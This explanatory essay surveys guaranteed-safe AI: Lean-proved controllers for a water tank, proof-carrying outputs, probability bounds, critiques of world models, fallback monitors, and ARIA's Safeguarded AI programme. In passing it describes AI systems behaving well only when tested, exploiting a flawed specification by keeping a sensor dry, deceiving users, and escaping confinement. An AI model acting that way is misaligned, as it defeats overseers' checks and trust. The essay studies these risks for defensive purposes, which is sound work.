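A water tank that holds 100 litres makes a small example. At each step a controller decides how much water to pump in, and rain adds up to 5 litres more:

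```lean
def levelAfter (level pump rain : Nat) : Nat := level + pump + rain

def Safe (level pump : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ rain, rain ≤ 5 → levelAfter level pump rain ≤ 100

def Approved (level : Nat) : Type := { pump : Nat // Safe level pump }

def proposal : Approved 90 :=
  ⟨5, fun rain h => by unfold levelAfter; omega⟩
```

The world model consists of `levelAfter` and the limit on rain. The specification is that the level stays at or below 100, and Lean's kernel is the verifier. With 90 litres in the tank, the controller can propose pumping 5 more, because even the heaviest rain then brings the level to exactly 100. It can't propose 6, because no proof of `Safe 90 6` exists.

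The model allows for any amount of rain up to 5 litres instead of predicting how much will fall, and the proof has to cover every amount in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, since nobody can predict it accurately. But a more cautious model permits fewer actions. If it allowed for 20 litres of rain, the controller could never fill the tank above 80 litres.

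Most real systems are too complicated for a proof this simple, so Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. They rank the possible versions of each part:

| Part | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
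| Specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything that people might want in any situation |
| Verifier | No measurable guarantee | Automated tests that search for failures | A proof short enough for people to read |

### Arguments for proofs in high-stakes use

Tests check only a sample of the cases that a proof would cover. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without a safety driver having to step in, which suggests that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails exactly that often still has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so 95 per cent confidence requires about three million failure-free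 miles. Showing with the same confidence, by tests alone, that a machine fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 machines.

Test results also become unreliable when conditions change. If other drivers learn that self-driving cars always give way, they may start cutting in front of them. And an AI system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests.

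High-stakes systems need tests as well as proofs, because a proof covers every case in a model of the system but doesn't run the real machine. For example, Gopinathan's tests of lean-zip found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof had assumed to be correct.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the assurance of critical systems, argue that testing has to be combined with a nearly complete understanding of how the critical components behave. They consider such an understanding infeasible for neural networks, so they prefer to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers understand and that can block dangerous behaviour.

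A proof can be checked without trusting its author, so proofs would be valuable when an AI system might deceive its users, and between rival companies or countries. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, some of which were possible only because each side could verify what the other was doing.

Tegmark and Omohundro add that the guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable, because no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable. But a more capable author is also better at finding errors in the checker, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed, and at exploiting a poor specification. Suppose the specification for the tank limits the reading on a sensor instead of the water level. A strong controller that benefits from pumping more might learn to keep the sensor dry, though a weak one would never notice the difference. Dalrymple and colleagues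 acknowledge that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a strong planner is working against it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety without a proof is impossible. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models has a proof. Since a computer has finitely many states, they say, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. They are right that an unprovable safety property of a finite machine can be violated, because either some sequence of steps breaks the property or a list of all the reachable states proves that none does. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so the proof might be too long to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe, and a flaw may be just as hard to find.

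### Proof-carrying outputs for taxes, driving and recommendations

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the idea to individual decisions under published rules and call it *proof-carrying output*. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a condition φ that a program can always settle with a yes or no. An output y complies with the rules for a signed input x if φ(x, y) = 1. The procedure has four steps:

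1. The AI system returns an answer with a proof that a machine can check.
2. Independent validators confirm that the inputs lead to this answer under the published rules.
3. The person or organisation relying on the answer makes a cryptographic commitment to the query, the specification, the answer, the proof, the time and the validator's version, and records it in a ledger that nobody can rewrite.
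4. They act on the answer and reveal the proof only in an audit.

Like a sealed and dated envelope, the commitment hides its contents, but nobody can change them later or deny having relied on them. Avni and colleagues regard this record as their main contribution to security, because neither a model's answer nor a proof provides such a record on its own.

They demonstrate the framework on tax computation, the compliance of self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations, with working implementations in Rocq and in a logic for signals that change over time. Tax is the easiest of these to picture. A rule that taxes income above 12,000 at 20 per cent might look like this in Lean:

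```lean
def tax (income : Nat) : Nat := (income - 12000) / 5

example : tax 30000 = 3600 := rfl
```

For a rule this simple, a proof adds little because the validator could calculate the tax itself. A proof would be more useful for a claim that takes a long time to check directly, such as the claim that no other combination of 30 optional deductions gives a lower bill. There are more than a billion combinations, but a short argument might rule out nearly all of them.

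Rules for driving concern what happens over a period of time. One might require a car to stay more than 20 metres behind the car in front for the next ten seconds. A rule for recommendations might require that only the criteria shown to the user affect the ranking.

Avni and colleagues limit their framework to conditions involving finitely many cases or a finite period of time. They exclude free-form prose, so the method can't certify a chatbot's advice. They also leave open whether the inputs are authentic and the specification is right.

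Leaving inputs outside the proof matters much more for driving than for tax. Tax law already treats certain documents as the basis for a decision, and forging one is illegal. A vehicle must infer its inputs from cameras and other sensors. If the sensors miss the car in front, the vehicle can produce a valid proof about a road without that car.

### Adding up the ways to be wrong

If an action with an accepted proof breaks the intended safety requirement, then the world model, the specification or the checker must have been wrong. The chance of harm is therefore at most the sum of the three chances:

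P(harm) ≤ P(model wrong) + P(specification wrong) + P(checker wrong).

If these are 1 per cent, 1 per cent and one in a million, the limit is 2.0001 per cent. A perfect checker would lower it only to 2 per cent.

Requiring a proof still helps. If the AI system's actions would break the specification 5 per cent of the time without a proof requirement, the limit would be 7 per cent. The requirement replaces that 5 per cent with one in a million. Any further improvement then has to come almost entirely from the model and the specification, and no kernel can check either against the world.

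The figures are illustrative, and 1 per cent may be optimistic for a specification. The audit of CLEVER found errors in half its specifications, even though they were for short programs with clear requirements.

Errors in the world model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that provably meets its specification for n steps then meets it in reality with probability at least

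(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a thousand, this is only about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day, so guaranteeing 99 per cent for the whole day would require an ε of about one in 8.6 million. As one remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving the system for a short period and verifying it again before extending the approval. This keeps n small for each proof, but the risk still adds up over a year unless the new observations also improve the model.

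*Proof of Execution* (2026), which presents a way to control the actions of AI agents, includes its assumptions about deployment as separate terms in its bound. The paper derives one of these, that the record of actions is complete, from a design in which only the component that carries out actions holds the credentials to do so. This shows engineers what they have to get right, because a proof requirement is useless if the AI system has another way to act.

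### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, who wrote a critique of both position papers, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out design errors in a landing computer, but this could not guarantee that the rover would land safely or that the computer would not short-circuit. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Eliminating every software failure would therefore still leave a failure rate of about 40 per cent.

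Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is only as strong as the knowledge behind it. Writing the model down is useful because regulators and critics can then challenge it. But much of Dickson's point still stands, because a guarantee that reflects a very uncertain model may be too weak to be useful.

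Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. According to Dickson, this would take a detailed simulation of how a virus affects the human body. In 2022 researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the data would be hard too. A map of one cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the brain's volume, took up 1.4 petabytes, so a complete map at the same resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

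Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, a less ambitious specification that would avoid the simulation. If the specification lists the forbidden sequences, the proof is an ordinary one about software. The machine could still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. Allowing only sequences from an approved list would be safer but would block much legitimate research. Dickson is right that nobody can currently prove a sequence harmless, though excluding known dangers is still worthwhile.

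Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. The attacker's knowledge may also be buried in a network's weights, where people can't inspect it.

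Omohundro replied to Dickson, agreeing with most of his specific points but arguing that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones. He added that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have well-tested models based on them. He also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a doctoral level by 2026. The Lean proofs of that year support this forecast, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He had doubts about modelling and measurement, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't provide evidence about either.

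Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser but can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. Its maker may have changed a circuit or added a backdoor. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that the proofs would need continual physical inspections, which removes much of the appeal of a certificate that anyone can check. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, but they list proving that such detection works as an unsolved problem.

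### When no proof arrives

A checker that blocks every unproved action can itself cause harm. With 97 litres in the tank, `Approved 97` has no elements. Even pumping nothing doesn't qualify, because 5 litres of rain would bring the level to 102. The system needs something else to do, such as opening a drain:

```lean
inductive Command where
  | pump (amount : Nat)
  | drain

def gate (level : Nat) : Option (Approved level) → Command
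  | some p => .pump p.val
  | none   => .drain
```

If the drain removes at least 5 litres per step, the level can't rise while the drain is open, so draining is safe from any level up to 100. The assumed drain rate is another claim about the world, and it becomes false if leaves block the drain.

For some systems, doing nothing is a safe default. If a program refuses to make a payment, the money stays where it is, and *Proof of Execution* requires that a refused action has no effect. But a car on a motorway can't safely switch off its controller. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For a self-driving car, the backup would have a shorter specification than the main controller and depend on weaker assumptions about the road. A monitor would check whether the main controller's assumptions still held and switch to the backup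 if they didn't.

Using the backup too often would cause problems. A missing proof may mean that the action is dangerous, or only that the prover ran out of time. If a controller acts once a second and finds no proof for 1 per cent of its actions, it will use the backup 864 times a day. A car that pulled over each time would be useless and dangerous. Attackers could also trigger the backup by creating situations where proofs are hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise a similar risk with hardware that disables itself when someone tampers with it.

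The specification also has to require that the system does its job. A controller that never offers a proof leaves the drain open permanently, which prevents overflow but also keeps the tank empty.

### Verified software around an unverified model

Quinn Dougherty makes a narrower case, arguing that a proof can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification matches the world. He doesn't expect to prove large networks correct, partly because of the results on compact proofs, and he doesn't think anyone can write a specification of human values that would hold up against a determined AI system. He regards verification as one of several imperfect layers of protection, each of which may stop what another lets through.

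He would use it to strengthen the software that AI systems might attack, such as SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers. He also proposes confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only by submitting pieces of code, each with a proof that the code meets a specification from the system's overseers. For now this approach suits only code that takes an input and returns a result, since proofs about code that sends messages or controls equipment are much less developed.

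This resembles the simple protective components that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. In a car, such a component has to recognise people to avoid hitting them, which usually takes another neural network. A login program doesn't have this problem because it gets its whole input as data. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is quite easy to specify that nobody gains access without valid credentials, and they recommend such projects as a first step.

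Verified software has also resisted attacks in practice. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. But such proofs don't cover faulty hardware or secrets leaked through timing, and Dougherty thinks a sufficiently capable AI system could probably still escape.

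Tegmark and Omohundro would consider this insufficient because they expect malicious AI to find and exploit any remaining weakness. According to Dougherty, Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between specifications and the world than rely on layers. Dalrymple and colleagues are closer to Dougherty. They recommend several layers of protection and say that partial successes, such as verified login systems, would be useful even if the more ambitious plans fail. Their view seems sounder because it doesn't depend on a model of human biology or on worldwide control of chips.

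### Safeguarded AI changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

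ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for this. It cancelled that part in 2025, shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected.

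Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a revised plan in May 2026. The £18 million now goes to open-source tools that help people and AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. She says the programme changed direction because AI is progressing faster and timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers has become less likely. It now concentrates on making society more resilient. The first application is cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools improve.

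The programme still includes the original architecture. For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup, and a certificate for how the three behave together. She also lists as open research questions two of the problems that critics raise: how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question, and how the people affected can have a say in its specification.

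Dalrymple has become more cautious about how soon full guarantees will be available. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), a report on his interview with The Guardian, he thinks it is most realistic to work on controlling and reducing AI's harms, because a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time.

In early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams, on its *Safeguarded AI* page, to build security software for practical use, with AI doing much of the proof work. Teams have to state which kinds of attack their proofs cover and which assumptions the proofs rely on. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each finished system to test the assumptions that the proofs don't check. ARIA had not yet named the winners of an earlier call for the same kind of work. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
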